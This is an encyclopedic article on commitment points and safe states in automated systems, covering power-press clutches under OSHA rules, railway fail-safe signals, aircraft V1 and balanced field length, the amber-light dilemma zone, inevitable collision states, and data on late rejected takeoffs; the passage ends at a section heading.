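# Commitment Points and Safe States in Automated and Autonomous Systems

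## What commitment points and safe states are

A commitment point is the point in an action after which stopping is either impossible or no longer the safer choice. A safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptably low and stays so for as long as needed. Engineers use the two ideas together when they design systems that act with little or no human help, such as aircraft, spacecraft, driverless cars, medical devices, power grids and, more recently, software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). They have to work out how late the system can still abort an action and which safe state it should then enter.

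### The power press

A mechanical power press stamps or cuts metal. A motor keeps a flywheel turning, and a clutch couples the flywheel to a crankshaft. Each turn of the crankshaft drives a slide down onto the work and back up. A worker who feeds the press by hand may have fingers between the dies, the shaped tools that close on the metal.

US workplace rules classify these presses by clutch type. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) *Definitions* (2019), a full revolution clutch, once tripped, cannot disengage until the crankshaft has completed a full revolution and the slide a full stroke, whereas a part revolution clutch can disengage at any point before then. The commitment point of a full-revolution press is therefore the moment it is tripped, and OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* treats its inability to stop after that as a hazard to the operator and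 other workers.

OSHA's regulation *Mechanical power presses* bars presence sensors from full-revolution presses, where detecting a hand is of little use because nothing can then halt the slide. It requires part-revolution presses to have a red stop control that immediately releases the clutch and applies the brake, overriding every other control.

The regulation also fixes how far the operator's hand controls must be from the dies. It assumes that a hand travels at 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. For two-hand controls on a part-revolution press the minimum distance is

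D = 63 × Ts

where Ts is the press's stopping time in seconds, measured about a quarter of the way through a turn of the crankshaft. On a full-revolution press the stopping time is no help, so the relevant time is how long the dies take to close after the trip:

D = 63 × (1/2 + 1/N) × T

Here T is the time for one revolution and N is the number of points per revolution at which the clutch can engage. The term 1/N covers the longest possible wait for an engaging point, and the half covers the half-turn that brings the slide down. If a press turns once a second and has one engaging point, the dies may take 1.5 seconds to close, so the controls must be more than 94.5 inches (2.4 metres) away. For a part-revolution press that runs at the same speed and can stop in 0.2 seconds, they need only be more than 12.6 inches (32 centimetres) away.

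The second press also has a commitment point, but it comes later. Its slide takes half a second to come down, so the last useful moment to hit the stop control is roughly 0.3 seconds into the stroke. After that, the brake still works but can't stop the slide before the dies close. As a brake wears, the press takes longer to stop and the commitment point moves earlier. This is why OSHA requires some presses to have a monitor that checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the safety distance has become too short.

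It is hard to say how many injuries the ability to stop prevents. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) lists 204 reported incidents with 388 injuries from 2007 through 2015, 39 percent of them finger amputations, but it does not separate the two kinds of press, and the agency suspects under-reporting. In one suggestive case it describes, Interlake Stamping, an Ohio company, had special permission from 1976 to let a sensor start each stroke once the danger zone was clear and stop the slide if anything entered. OSHA considers mid-stroke stopping essential to this way of working. Interlake found that productivity had risen 30 percent after five years, and no worker was injured using the system in 26 years. This is one firm's record, and Interlake removed the system in 2013 because of the cost of meeting OSHA's conditions.

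### Aborts, deadlines and expensive decisions

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot or should not continue its normal task. To abort is to break off an action already begun and move to a fallback. The fallback is an activity, and the safe state is the condition it should lead to. On the part-revolution press, the fallback is to release the clutch and apply the brake, and the safe state is the slide at rest, held by the brake.

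A system can make two kinds of error when choosing whether to abort. A false abort is aborting when continuing would have been safe, and a missed abort is continuing when the system should have aborted. On the press, a false abort may spoil a piece of metal, while a missed abort may cause somebody to lose a hand, so the designer can tolerate many false aborts. Designers of other machines can tolerate fewer, because aborting those machines is itself dangerous.

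The definition of a commitment point covers cases where stopping is impossible, as with the full-revolution press, and cases where stopping is possible but riskier than continuing. An aircraft on its takeoff run reaches the second kind at V1, the highest speed at which the crew can take the first action to stop and still stop on the runway. Above V1, the brakes still work, but using them would probably send the aircraft off the end. This kind of commitment point depends on comparing the risks of stopping and continuing, which people can estimate wrongly or disagree about.

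A commitment point differs from a deadline. The clock or calendar sets a deadline, which can pass before anyone has started anything. A commitment point belongs to an action already under way, and it shifts with conditions such as speed and brake wear. Someone who lets a deadline pass usually loses the chance to act, but a system that does nothing before its commitment point can no longer call off the action. Designers often have to convert the commitment point into a time by which the system must have decided whether to continue.

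Expense does not create a commitment point either. Factory managers who have spent heavily on a production run will be reluctant to halt it, but they still can, and halting may well be the safer choice. The distinction is less clear when reversing would harm somebody, and the designer then has to count that harm among the risks of stopping.

### From monitoring to fallback and back

Systems with a fallback go through much the same cycle, whatever they are built from. The designer faces different questions at each step.

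1. The system monitors itself and its surroundings. What does it need to measure, can its sensors measure that directly, and how old is a reading by the time it arrives?
2. It judges whether it can go on safely. How near is the limit, and how sure should the system be before it acts?
3. It continues or aborts. Has the commitment point passed? Who or what has the authority to decide, and what happens if no decision comes?
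4. If it aborts, it moves to the fallback. How long does the switch take, what hazards lie on the way, and does the switch depend on the part that has just failed?
5. It leaves the fallback. Who decides that normal work can resume, and on what evidence?

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, address many of these questions for autonomous systems that leave the conditions they were designed for. Even detecting the limits of those conditions can be difficult. In one example, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, but its only rain sensor is the one that controls the windscreen wipers. The car therefore treats the threshold for rapid wiping as its limit, which is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit. In another example, a drone that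 can fly in winds below 15 kilometres per hour uses a limit of 12 to allow for slow or noisy readings. The drawback of such a margin is that the drone will sometimes abandon a flight in wind it could have handled.

They also want designers to check what happens as the system approaches the limit, crosses it and comes back. The system may detect the crossing too late or too early, miss it, or report one that has not happened. Near the limit, it may also switch rapidly between judging itself inside and outside. To prevent this, they propose that the system keep treating itself as outside for some minimum time and lean towards early detection. Their example is a ship that steers itself wherever the channel is wide enough. If the channel's width varies, the ship may repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back. It is dangerous for the ship to steer itself into a stretch that is too narrow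 or to give up control when the crew are not ready to take it.

Returning to normal operation needs as much care as aborting. Hawkins and colleagues map the possible transitions between autonomous and non-autonomous operation, both inside and outside the planned conditions. They count it as a system error when a system switches its autonomy on outside those conditions. Similarly, after a press loses power, OSHA does not allow the clutch to re-engage just because power has returned; the operator must trip the press again.

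No single fallback suits every problem. A robotic submarine that has sunk too deep can correct the problem by rising, but a car can't correct extreme weather. The University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes* says that handing control to a person may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others.

### Safe state in the standards

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a text of the first edition's vocabulary, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". EUC stands for equipment under control, meaning the machine or plant. IEC's second edition, under the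 same title (2010), has replaced the first.

The neighbouring entries keep this definition from being circular. They define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe state can therefore still carry some risk, and the same physical condition could stop counting as safe if society became less willing to accept that risk.

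According to a note to the definition, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, a drone that hovers while it waits for instructions is safe only while its battery and controller keep working. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, has nearly the same definition and also includes a warning that a state that is safe with regard to one hazard can make another more likely.

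ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), part of an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, reproduces its definition of a safe state as an item's operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". An item is, roughly, the vehicle system under examination. Like the general standard, ISO 26262 requires acceptable risk, not zero risk. The operating mode doesn't have to be a standstill. Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017), a railway entry in the IEC's online dictionary, describes an in-between case, a safe state with reduced functions.

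The automotive definition is narrower in one respect, because it applies only after a failure. In another situation that Hawkins and colleagues consider, a driverless car runs into a flash flood and may need a safe state even though nothing in the car has failed. Driverless-car engineers use a separate term, minimal risk condition, for the stable, stopped condition a vehicle is meant to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue.

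### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system enters or remains in a safe state when a fault occurs, as Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017) defines the term. For example, the brake on a power press needs outside power to release, so it grips when the power fails.

A fail-operational system keeps performing its task after a specified fault. It generally needs spare capacity, such as a second computer or power supply, and makes most sense where stopping is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight.

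Neither label means much until someone has listed the faults and described the safe condition. Electropedia's entry for *fail-safe* (2015) notes that the safe conditions need to be defined for each application. IEC 61508 has to cover equipment of any complexity, so IEC left out the concept of fail-safe, which it said may be of value when failure modes are well defined and the equipment is fairly simple.

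For most factory machinery, the safe state has been power off. In *Fault tolerance*, the control-equipment maker Pilz accepts this wherever stopping is safe, but notes that a hard stop can create hazards of its own. The German industry association ZVEI describes a compromise in which a machine keeps running for a limited time in a degraded condition after certain defined faults. Besides safety, Pilz cites customers' demand for machines that stop less often.

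### Railway origins

Much of this thinking is older than electronics. A semaphore signal is a pivoted arm on a post, and railway workers call its stop position "danger". On some early British signals, the arm dropped into a slot in the post to show that the line was clear. Railway Wonders of the World recounts that ice or snow sometimes froze the arm there, so the signal kept showing clear. On 21 January 1876, signals failed in a blizzard at Abbots Ripton in England, and an express from Edinburgh hit a coal train. A second express, coming the other way, then ran into the wreckage. Thirteen people died in the two collisions.

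The remedy was to design signals so that a broken one falls to the stop position. Rabady and Byson (1916) patented a late version in *Improvements in or relating to Railway Signal-operating Mechanism*. A weight resting on the foot of a rod moves the arm to clear. If the signal wire breaks, the weight drags a slotted lever off its pivot and falls away from the rod, and the arm returns to danger. Electric signals can do the same with a relay that needs current to show green, so that a broken wire or a flat battery gives red. A stray wire touching the circuit can still feed the relay and produce a false green, so engineers guard against this by making the relay depend on two circuits at once.

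Brakes followed the same principle. *Power to order certain provisions to be made for public safety*, a section of the 1889 railway Act in the Irish Statute Book, empowered the Board of Trade to order continuous brakes on passenger trains, which had to apply themselves if their continuity failed. All such devices rely on a stopped train being safe. This is usually true, but the second collision at Abbots Ripton showed that it depends on the other trains stopping as well.

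The dead man's handle extends the principle from the equipment to the driver. The driver has to hold the handle in position for the train to run, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes, so the train should stop if the driver collapses. The handle detects only release, so the train can keep running if the driver slumps onto it or wedges it down for comfort. Part-revolution presses use a similar control. According to OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses » Mechanical Part Revolution*, the operator has to keep both controls pressed throughout the stroke, and releasing either one stops the press.

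## How a commitment point is calculated

The commitment point of a power press can be calculated from a single stopping time, because the slide is harmless once it stops. For most machines, continuing can also be safe, so the designer has to calculate both the latest point at which the machine can still stop and the earliest point from which it can safely finish. Aircraft engineers have worked this out in great detail for the takeoff run. If an engine fails on the runway, the crew can either brake or take off on the remaining power, and each option needs a certain length of runway.

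### Stopping distance and going distance

In its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relates V1 to two distances.

The accelerate-stop distance is the length of runway an aircraft needs to accelerate with all engines running, have an engine failure or other event at least one second before V1, begin stopping at V1 and come to rest. The FAA assumes full wheel braking and raised speedbrakes, wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels harder onto the runway. On a dry runway, it does not count reverse thrust.

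The engine-out accelerate-go distance also covers a takeoff in which an engine fails at least one second before V1, but the crew continue, lift off and reach a height of 35 feet (10.7 metres).

Raising V1 lengthens the accelerate-stop distance, because the aircraft has to stop from a higher speed. It shortens the accelerate-go distance, because all the engines have pushed for longer before one fails. A simplified model shows the trade-off:

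stop distance = V1²/2a + 2V1 + V1²/2b

go distance = V1²/2a + (VL² − V1²)/2c + h

Both formulas start with the distance needed to reach V1 at acceleration a. In the first, the FAA adds 2V1, the distance covered in two seconds at V1, as an allowance. The last term is the braking distance at deceleration b. In the second, the aircraft gains speed at the lower rate c until it lifts off at speed VL, then covers a distance h while climbing to 35 feet.

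Suppose an aircraft accelerates at 2.06 m/s² (4 knots per second) with all engines running and at 0.9 m/s² with one failed. It brakes at 3 m/s², lifts off at 165 knots and needs 450 metres for the climb. These figures are invented but roughly right for a twin-engine jet. For simplicity, assume the engine fails at V1.

| V1 (knots) | Stop distance (m) | Go distance (m) | Runway needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
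| 145 | 2,430 | 2,710 | 2,710 |
| 150 | 2,590 | 2,590 | 2,590 |
| 155 | 2,760 | 2,470 | 2,760 |

The aircraft needs the shortest runway when the two distances are equal, which here happens at 150 knots. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid Announcement of Availability* (1994) calls this runway length the balanced field length.

Airlines usually have to calculate the greatest takeoff weight for a given runway, since it is easier to take weight off an aircraft than to lengthen a runway. As V1 rises, the maximum weight for a safe stop falls and the maximum weight for a safe engine-out takeoff rises. The greatest weight that satisfies both requirements is at the V1 where these two limits are equal. The FAA also requires the runway to be at least 115 percent of the distance the aircraft needs with every engine working. This third rule often sets the limit for four-engine aircraft, which lose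 only a quarter of their thrust when an engine fails. Twin-engine aircraft lose half, so one of the engine-out distances usually limits them.

V1 also has upper limits that do not depend on runway length. It may not exceed the speed at which the pilot raises the nose, or the highest speed from which the brakes can absorb the energy of a stop.

An aircraft at V1 has usually used more than half of its runway. In the example, it reaches 150 knots after about 1,450 of the 2,590 metres. Albright (2024), a pilot who has flown Boeing 747s and Gulfstream business jets, recalls a flight engineer who expected to have half the runway left at V1. Albright asked the engineer to check the distance markers on their next takeoff. The runway was just over 10,000 feet long, and the marker at V1 showed 3,000 feet (914 metres) left.

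### The seconds around V1

Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed". The FAA considers this misleading, because a pilot who starts deciding at V1 will begin to stop at a higher speed. By V1 the pilot must have noticed the problem, judged it and taken the first action, such as applying the brakes.

The one-second minimum between the failure and V1 gives the pilot time to notice the failure and react. It exists because test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know that an abort is coming and react predictably fast. If the flight tests show a longer interval, the manufacturer has to use that instead. Albright lists 1.25 seconds for the Gulfstream V, and 1.0 second for the Gulfstream G450 and the newer Boeing 737s.

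After the first action, the crew still have to finish applying the brakes, closing the throttles and raising the speedbrakes. In tests this typically takes a second or less. The two-second allowance gives an average crew more time to complete these steps. Under the present rule, the manufacturer multiplies V1 by two seconds and adds the result to the stopping distance. At a V1 of 150 knots, this adds 154 metres. The FAA stresses that the allowance is not time for deciding whether to stop.

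Some pilots have been taught otherwise. At a refresher course in about 2016, Albright heard an instructor tell the class that V1 included a two-second reaction time. The instructor then asked a younger pilot how to respond if several red warning messages appeared at V1. The pilot proposed using the two seconds to read them.

Older rules may have contributed to the confusion. According to Albright, the FAA's definition before about 1998 let manufacturers write their own, and some manuals gave the crew several seconds after V1 to decide and act. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had already asked for a clearer definition and, in a letter to the FAA, recommended calling V1 the "takeoff commitment speed" (NTSB, 1990).

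Because a crew needs time to react, they can abort only for a failure that happens some time before V1. If an aircraft with a V1 of 150 knots accelerates at 4 knots per second and the crew takes one second to react, the cutoff is 146 knots. In *Rejected take-offs aren't new*, OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, puts pilots' average reaction time at two to four seconds but doesn't name a source. If that is right, the cutoff falls to between 134 and 142 knots, and the one-second minimum is optimistic for anything less obvious than a dead engine. Airlines can avoid losing more time to the V1 call by having the pilot who is watching the instruments finish saying "V1" as the aircraft reaches that speed.

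### What a late abort costs

The effect of a late abort follows from the same simple model. Suppose the crew should have started braking at V1 but start t seconds later, with the aircraft still accelerating at a. The extra distance is

extra distance = (1 + a/b) × (V1·t + ½a·t²)

The second bracketed term is the distance travelled during the delay. The factor in front of it accounts for the extra speed the brakes must then remove.

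With a V1 of 150 knots (77.2 m/s), acceleration of 4 knots per second, braking at 3 m/s² and a two-second delay, the aircraft covers 158 metres before it starts to slow. By then it has reached 158 knots, and the extra 8 knots add 109 metres to the braking distance. It therefore needs about 267 metres more runway than planned.

The aircraft passes the planned stopping point at √(2 × 3 × 267), or about 40 m/s (78 knots). Even with a delay of one second, it would pass that point at about 55 knots. These speeds are so high because braking removes most of an aircraft's speed near the end of the braking distance. If the runway ends a tenth of the braking distance too soon, the aircraft still has almost a third of its initial speed when it reaches the end.

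The model leaves out air resistance, reverse thrust and the loss of acceleration after an engine failure, all of which would reduce the overrun. It also leaves out burst tyres, water on the runway and the time the brakes and speedbrakes take to become fully effective, all of which would increase it.

An FAA chart for a typical large, heavy jet plots the speed at the end of the runway against how far above V1 the jet was when the crew began to stop. The FAA assumes that the crew use all the transition time allowed, brake as hard as possible and do not use reverse thrust. It treats the resulting speed as a minimum and expects most real cases to be faster. It also estimates that a delay of a second or two uses several hundred extra feet of runway, which fits the model's 430 feet for one second and 880 for two.

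OPSGROUP gives a speed of 50 to 70 knots at the runway's end for an abort started two seconds late on a balanced field. The model gives 78 knots, and the two-second allowance may explain the difference. If the crew used none of the allowance, its 154 metres would be available for stopping, which would cut the overrun to 113 metres and the speed at the runway's end to about 51 knots. Real crews will use some of it, so a speed between 51 and 78 knots is reasonable.

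Albright works through a similar case for a Gulfstream V with a V1 of 130 knots. Albright estimates that starting the abort about two seconds later, at 140 knots, adds 500 feet to the distance needed to stop. This is probably too low, because the aircraft would cover about 455 feet in those two seconds and then need more distance to brake from 140 to 130 knots. Albright also calculates that the brakes would have to absorb 15 percent more energy, which matters even on a long runway.

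### Two limits that can overlap, meet or leave a gap

V1 has two limits, which coincide on a balanced field. The FAA calls them maximum V1, the highest speed from which the aircraft can still stop in the distance available, and minimum V1, the lowest speed from which it can safely continue the takeoff after an engine failure.

On a longer runway, the two speed ranges overlap. With 2,800 metres, the aircraft in the example can stop from any speed up to 156 knots and can continue after an engine failure at 141 knots or more. Between these speeds, it can do either. This is usual because most airliners take off below the maximum weight the runway allows.

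So a crew can sometimes abort after V1 and still stop on the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 takeoff on 4 June 2010 in which the nose began to rise by itself just after the captain called V1. The first officer aborted, and the aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of a 3,000-metre runway. Pilots can't count on such a margin, because few airlines tell them how much spare runway they have. The FAA therefore advises them to treat V1 as a firm limit, however much runway seems to remain, unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

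On a shorter runway, the two limits leave a gap. On a 2,500-metre runway, the example aircraft can stop from no more than 147 knots but must reach 154 knots to meet the requirement for continuing the takeoff. If an engine failed at 150 knots, neither stopping nor continuing would meet the rules. Airlines must prevent this by reducing the aircraft's weight until the gap closes.

Failing to stop would be more serious than falling slightly short of the requirement for continuing the takeoff, because an aircraft that fails to stop runs off the end of the runway, while one that continues may only be lower than planned. The FAA estimates that an engine failure two seconds before V1, instead of one, still leaves the aircraft 15 to 30 feet above the end of a limiting runway. That height may be enough if there are no obstacles.

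### The amber light

A driver approaching a traffic light can face the same gap, and no rule about weight prevents it. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) analysed a car travelling at the speed limit when the light turns amber.

The car can stop comfortably only if it is at least a certain distance from the intersection:

xc = vδ + v²/2a

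Here v is its speed, δ the driver's reaction time and a the hardest acceptable braking. If the car keeps its speed, it can clear the intersection before red only if it is no farther away than

x0 = vτ − (w + L)

where τ is the length of the amber, w the width of the intersection and L the length of the car.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a one-second reaction time and braking of 3 m/s², needs 86.7 metres to stop. If the amber lasts 4 seconds and the car has 20 metres to clear, including its own length, it can get through before red from 60 metres or less. Between 60 and 86.7 metres from the stopping line, it can neither stop in time nor get through before red. Gazis and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. A car that is 75 metres away when the light turns amber and continues at 20 m/s would be 5 metres past the line when the light turned red, and would need another 0.75 seconds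 to get clear.

Setting x0 equal to xc gives the shortest amber that closes the gap:

τ = δ + v/2a + (w + L)/v

For this car, the required time is 5.33 seconds. Traffic engineers can also divide that time between amber and an all-red period, when the light is red in every direction. In *Right of Way Change*, a University of Idaho teaching chapter, the amber gives the car time to reach the stop line and the all-red period gives it time to cross the junction. This junction would then need 4.33 seconds of amber followed by one second of all-red.

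Gazis and colleagues timed the amber lights on 15 approaches to intersections and compared them with the durations given by their formula. They used the average reaction time they had observed, 1.14 seconds, and assumed braking at a third of the acceleration of gravity. The amber was long enough on only one approach.

This gap, unlike the edge of a runway, depends partly on what counts as acceptable. A driver willing to brake at 5 m/s² could stop from 60 metres, and the gap in the example would disappear. But braking that hard, at about half the acceleration of gravity, would be unpleasant for the passengers and risky with another car close behind. A driver already at the speed limit would have to exceed it to speed up, and this may not work anyway, because a good car of the time could accelerate at only about 0.08 of the acceleration of gravity at 65 miles (105 kilometres) per hour.

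The formula can also give a longer minimum amber for a very slow car, because the car takes longer to cross. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later found that if engineers set the amber for cars at the speed limit, a slower driver who is too close to stop can still clear the intersection by accelerating, without exceeding the limit.

In *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, Olson and Rothery (1961) watched drivers at five intersections in three speed zones and found no evidence that they treat a longer amber as extra green. If drivers did, the gap would come back. Five intersections is a small sample, but the result counts against this objection to longer ambers.

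Traffic Technology Today points out that driverless cars face the same choice. They may react faster than people, which moves the last stopping point closer to the intersection, but faster reactions do not shorten the braking distance. A car also needs the duration of the amber light to calculate x0.

### Reachable sets and inevitable collisions

An aircraft taking off and a car approaching a traffic light each move along a line, so a single speed or distance can mark each limit. A robot among moving people can enter and escape dangerous situations in many more ways. Engineers describe this kind of problem with sets of states, where a state includes the system's position, its speed and anything else that affects what it can do next.

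The reachable set of a state contains every state the system could get to from there with the controls it has. Let S be the states from which at least one available sequence of controls brings the system safely to its safe state. Let G be the states from which at least one sequence completes the action safely. As the action proceeds, the system passes through a series of states x(t), and two times matter:

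tS = the latest time at which x(t) is in S

tG = the earliest time at which x(t) is in G

If tG comes before tS, the limits overlap, and the designer can place the commitment point between them by comparing the risks. If the times are equal, the limits meet, as on a balanced field. If tG comes after tS, there is a gap during which the system is in neither S nor G. This formulation assumes that the system leaves S once and enters G once. If conditions change during the action, it may leave S and enter G several times, so there is no single commitment point.

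Roboticists call the worst states in such a gap inevitable collision states. From one of these states, every available sequence of controls leads to a collision at some later time. A reachable set that touches an obstacle isn't enough to establish this, because it shows only that a collision is possible.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 metres from a fallen tree. If it immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop. A collision is therefore inevitable if the car can only brake, but may be avoidable if it can also steer into a clear lane. A planner that considers only a few manoeuvres will label too many states as inevitable collisions, though this errs on the side of caution. The label also doesn't indicate how severe a collision would be. In this example, full braking would reduce the speed at impact from 20 m/s to 6.3 m/s.

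The car in the amber-light example is usually not in an inevitable collision state. It may be able to run the red light without a collision, or stop by braking uncomfortably hard. Its gap comes from the signal timing, the speed limit and a chosen level of braking, so engineers can close it by changing one of these. When a gap comes from physics alone, they have to keep the system from entering it.

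Checking every possible sequence of controls into the indefinite future is rarely practical. A common shortcut is to check one prepared backup manoeuvre, such as braking in lane, and keep the system in situations from which that manoeuvre can still bring it to safety. These situations are called the manoeuvre's recoverable set.

### What uncertainty does to the calculation

A calculated commitment point is only as reliable as its inputs. The FAA warns that the conditions used to calculate V1 may not account for everything that affects a takeoff, including runway friction and failures other than engine failure.

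Friction has the largest effect on stopping. If water reduces the example aircraft's braking from 3 to 2 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop on 2,590 metres falls from 150 to 137 knots. The lowest speed from which it can continue the takeoff stays at about 150 knots, or rises if slush slows the aircraft. On a runway that was exactly long enough when dry, there is now a gap of at least 13 knots in which the aircraft can do neither. Lowering V1 to 137 knots would ensure that the aircraft could stop, but would leave too little runway for an engine-out takeoff, so the FAA allows a reduced V1 only if the aircraft still meets the requirements for continuing the takeoff. Otherwise the aircraft must be lighter. The runway surface can reduce the loss of braking. A manufacturer measured about 90 percent of the dry stopping force on one well-kept grooved runway that was thoroughly soaked.

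Average friction is a poor basis for calculating stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a one-second reaction time needs 86.7 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If the braking is equally likely to be 2 or 4 m/s², the average is still 3 m/s², but the car needs either 120 or 70 metres, an average of 95. The average distance is longer because poor grip adds more distance than good grip saves. More importantly, a car that allowed only 86.7 metres would fail to stop within that distance half the time. The designer has to decide how often the stop must succeed, then assume a braking value low enough to achieve that success rate.

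Equipment can also perform worse than the calculation assumes. NTSB's *Continental Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-10-10, N68045, Los Angeles, California* (1979) describes a crew that aborted takeoff after a loud noise just before a V1 of 156 knots, but the aircraft still ran off the runway. Another DC-10 overran the runway at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988. NTSB's *Brake Performance of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10-30/40* reports that its brakes failed at 36 percent of the energy they should have been able to absorb. The manufacturer had followed approved procedures, but these tested only new brakes, so the calculation left out wear. Wear moves the commitment point earlier, as it does on a power press.

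Errors in weight are harder to notice because crews watch their speed, not their position on the runway. The aircraft reaches V1 at the intended point on the runway only if it accelerates as planned. If excess weight cuts the example aircraft's acceleration by a tenth, the instruments still show the right V1, but the aircraft reaches 150 knots about 160 metres farther along, which uses up the whole two-second allowance.

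The same thing happens if the crew enter the wrong runway length. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, describes a Boeing 737 that left Lisbon on 3 March 2021. Both pilots had calculated the takeoff for the full runway but started from an intersection partway along it. The aircraft became airborne just before the runway ended and would probably have overrun if the crew had aborted at high speed.

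Other people's behaviour is the hardest input to predict. The University of Idaho chapter uses 303 observations of vehicles on a Los Angeles street as the light turned amber. At the same distance from the intersection, some drivers stopped and others went through, so when a car brakes there, the driver behind may not. The time needed also depends on the vehicle. By the chapter's formula, a car at 35 miles per hour needs 4.7 seconds of amber and red clearance at a 40-foot-wide intersection, while a 58-foot truck that brakes at 6.4 feet per second squared needs 6.9 seconds.

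An engineer can handle such differences by requiring a manoeuvre that works against every behaviour on a list. If the list includes everything that is physically possible, no state on a two-way road is safe, because an oncoming car could always swerve. If it includes only lawful driving, the calculation leaves out the lawbreakers who cause many of the problems. The engineer has to choose a list between these extremes, and two competent teams may choose different lists and calculate different commitment points for the same car on the same road.

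A cautious estimate of any of these inputs moves the last stopping point earlier and the first going point later. A designer who adds a margin to both points may turn a calculated overlap into a gap. Closing that gap requires a change to the system or its operating conditions, such as a longer runway, a lighter aircraft, a lower approach speed or a longer amber light.

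## Whether pilots abort when the rules say they should

On takeoff, a crew may abort up to V1 and should continue after it unless the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. On landing, a crew should go around (break off the approach and climb away) if the aircraft's speed, path or settings are outside the airline's limits at or below a certain height. Some crews break the takeoff rule by aborting too late, and nearly all crews who should go around under the landing rule continue the approach instead.

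### Takeoffs aborted too late

Most pilots have little experience of aborting a takeoff. The FAA estimates that crews of Western-built jets abort about one takeoff in 3,000, so a long-haul pilot who makes eight departures a month would abort one about every 30 years. More than 75 percent of aborts begin at 80 knots or less, when stopping is easy, and only about 2 percent begin above 120 knots.

The FAA's takeoff guide covers 97 aborts between 1959 and 2003 that ended in an overrun. Of these, 57 were accidents, which killed more than 400 people in total, and 40 were serious incidents. In 55 percent of the cases, the crew began to stop above V1. About 52 percent would count as false aborts, because the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed. Engine trouble prompted only about a fifth of the aborts. In one accident, the crew aborted after the co-pilot's side window opened 4 knots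 above V1. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit a blast fence and caught fire.

*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examines 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to abort after V1, though they may have decided to stop before then. The sample includes turboprops and smaller jets. In 90 percent of the cases, the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

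The sample usually leaves out crews who aborted late and stopped without harm, so it does not show that nine in ten aborts above V1 end in an overrun. The FAA estimates that there were 143,000 aborts up to 2003, and its figures put roughly 2 percent of them, or about 2,900, above 120 knots. Even if all 97 overruns came from this group, about 97 percent of these fast aborts ended on the runway. Many of them must have begun below V1, so this is not the success rate for late aborts, which nobody seems to know.

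Successful decisions to continue are missing from the data too. The FAA found virtually no airline flight in which the crew continued and the aircraft then proved unable to fly, which is good evidence for continuing when in doubt. But it notes that when a crew continue with a burst tyre or a warning light and land normally, the event is rarely reported outside the airline. So it is unknown whether ten crews correctly continued for each one that wrongly aborted after V1, or a thousand did.

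### Judging an abort in hindsight

Van Es also judged whether each crew had been right to abort. The published percentages imply the following numbers of cases:

| Verdict | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Should have continued | 32 (51%) | 32 (44%) |
| Right to abort | 21 (33%) | 23 (32%) |
| Unknown | 10 (16%) | 17 (24%) |
| Total | 63 | 72 |

The apparent fall in the unwarranted share, from 51 to 44 percent, comes mostly from the larger number of unknown cases in the later period. Among cases with a verdict, the share was 60 percent in the earlier period and 58 percent in the later one.

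These verdicts rely on facts that the crew did not have. On 20 March 1993, a Boeing 747 taking off from Frankfurt sucked a buzzard into one of its four engines. The captain had just seen two buzzards over the runway and reasonably believed that both engines on the left wing were damaged. The captain aborted at 177 knots, above V1, and steered off the side of the runway to avoid hitting landing equipment beyond the end. An investigator can establish afterwards that the bird hit only one engine, but the captain had a second or two to decide. The FAA makes a similar concession about its 52 percent figure, since no analyst can be certain what would have happened if those crews had continued.

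Van Es found that 77 percent of the aborts in the earlier period and 82 percent in the later one had causes other than the engines, such as a burst tyre, a wrong flap setting or a strange vibration. Van Es suggests these problems are harder to judge. The crew can confirm an engine failure on their instruments and then follow a rule that depends only on whether they have passed V1, but after a loud bang they have to work out for themselves whether the aircraft can fly. Their simulator training has also mostly been about engines.

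This can't be the whole explanation, because engine trouble was also the most common reason crews aborted when they should have taken off. It accounted for 50 percent of these aborts in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one, ahead of wheels and tyres at 16 and 25 percent. Crews therefore broke the rule even in the situation it was written for. The signs were often mixed, as when an engine failed, the whole aircraft shook, and the crew concluded that it was unsafe to fly.

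One remedy is to make some of these judgements in advance. According to SKYbrary, Airbus advises crews to continue the takeoff after a single tyre failure with no sign of other damage if they are already within 20 knots of V1.

### Whether training helped

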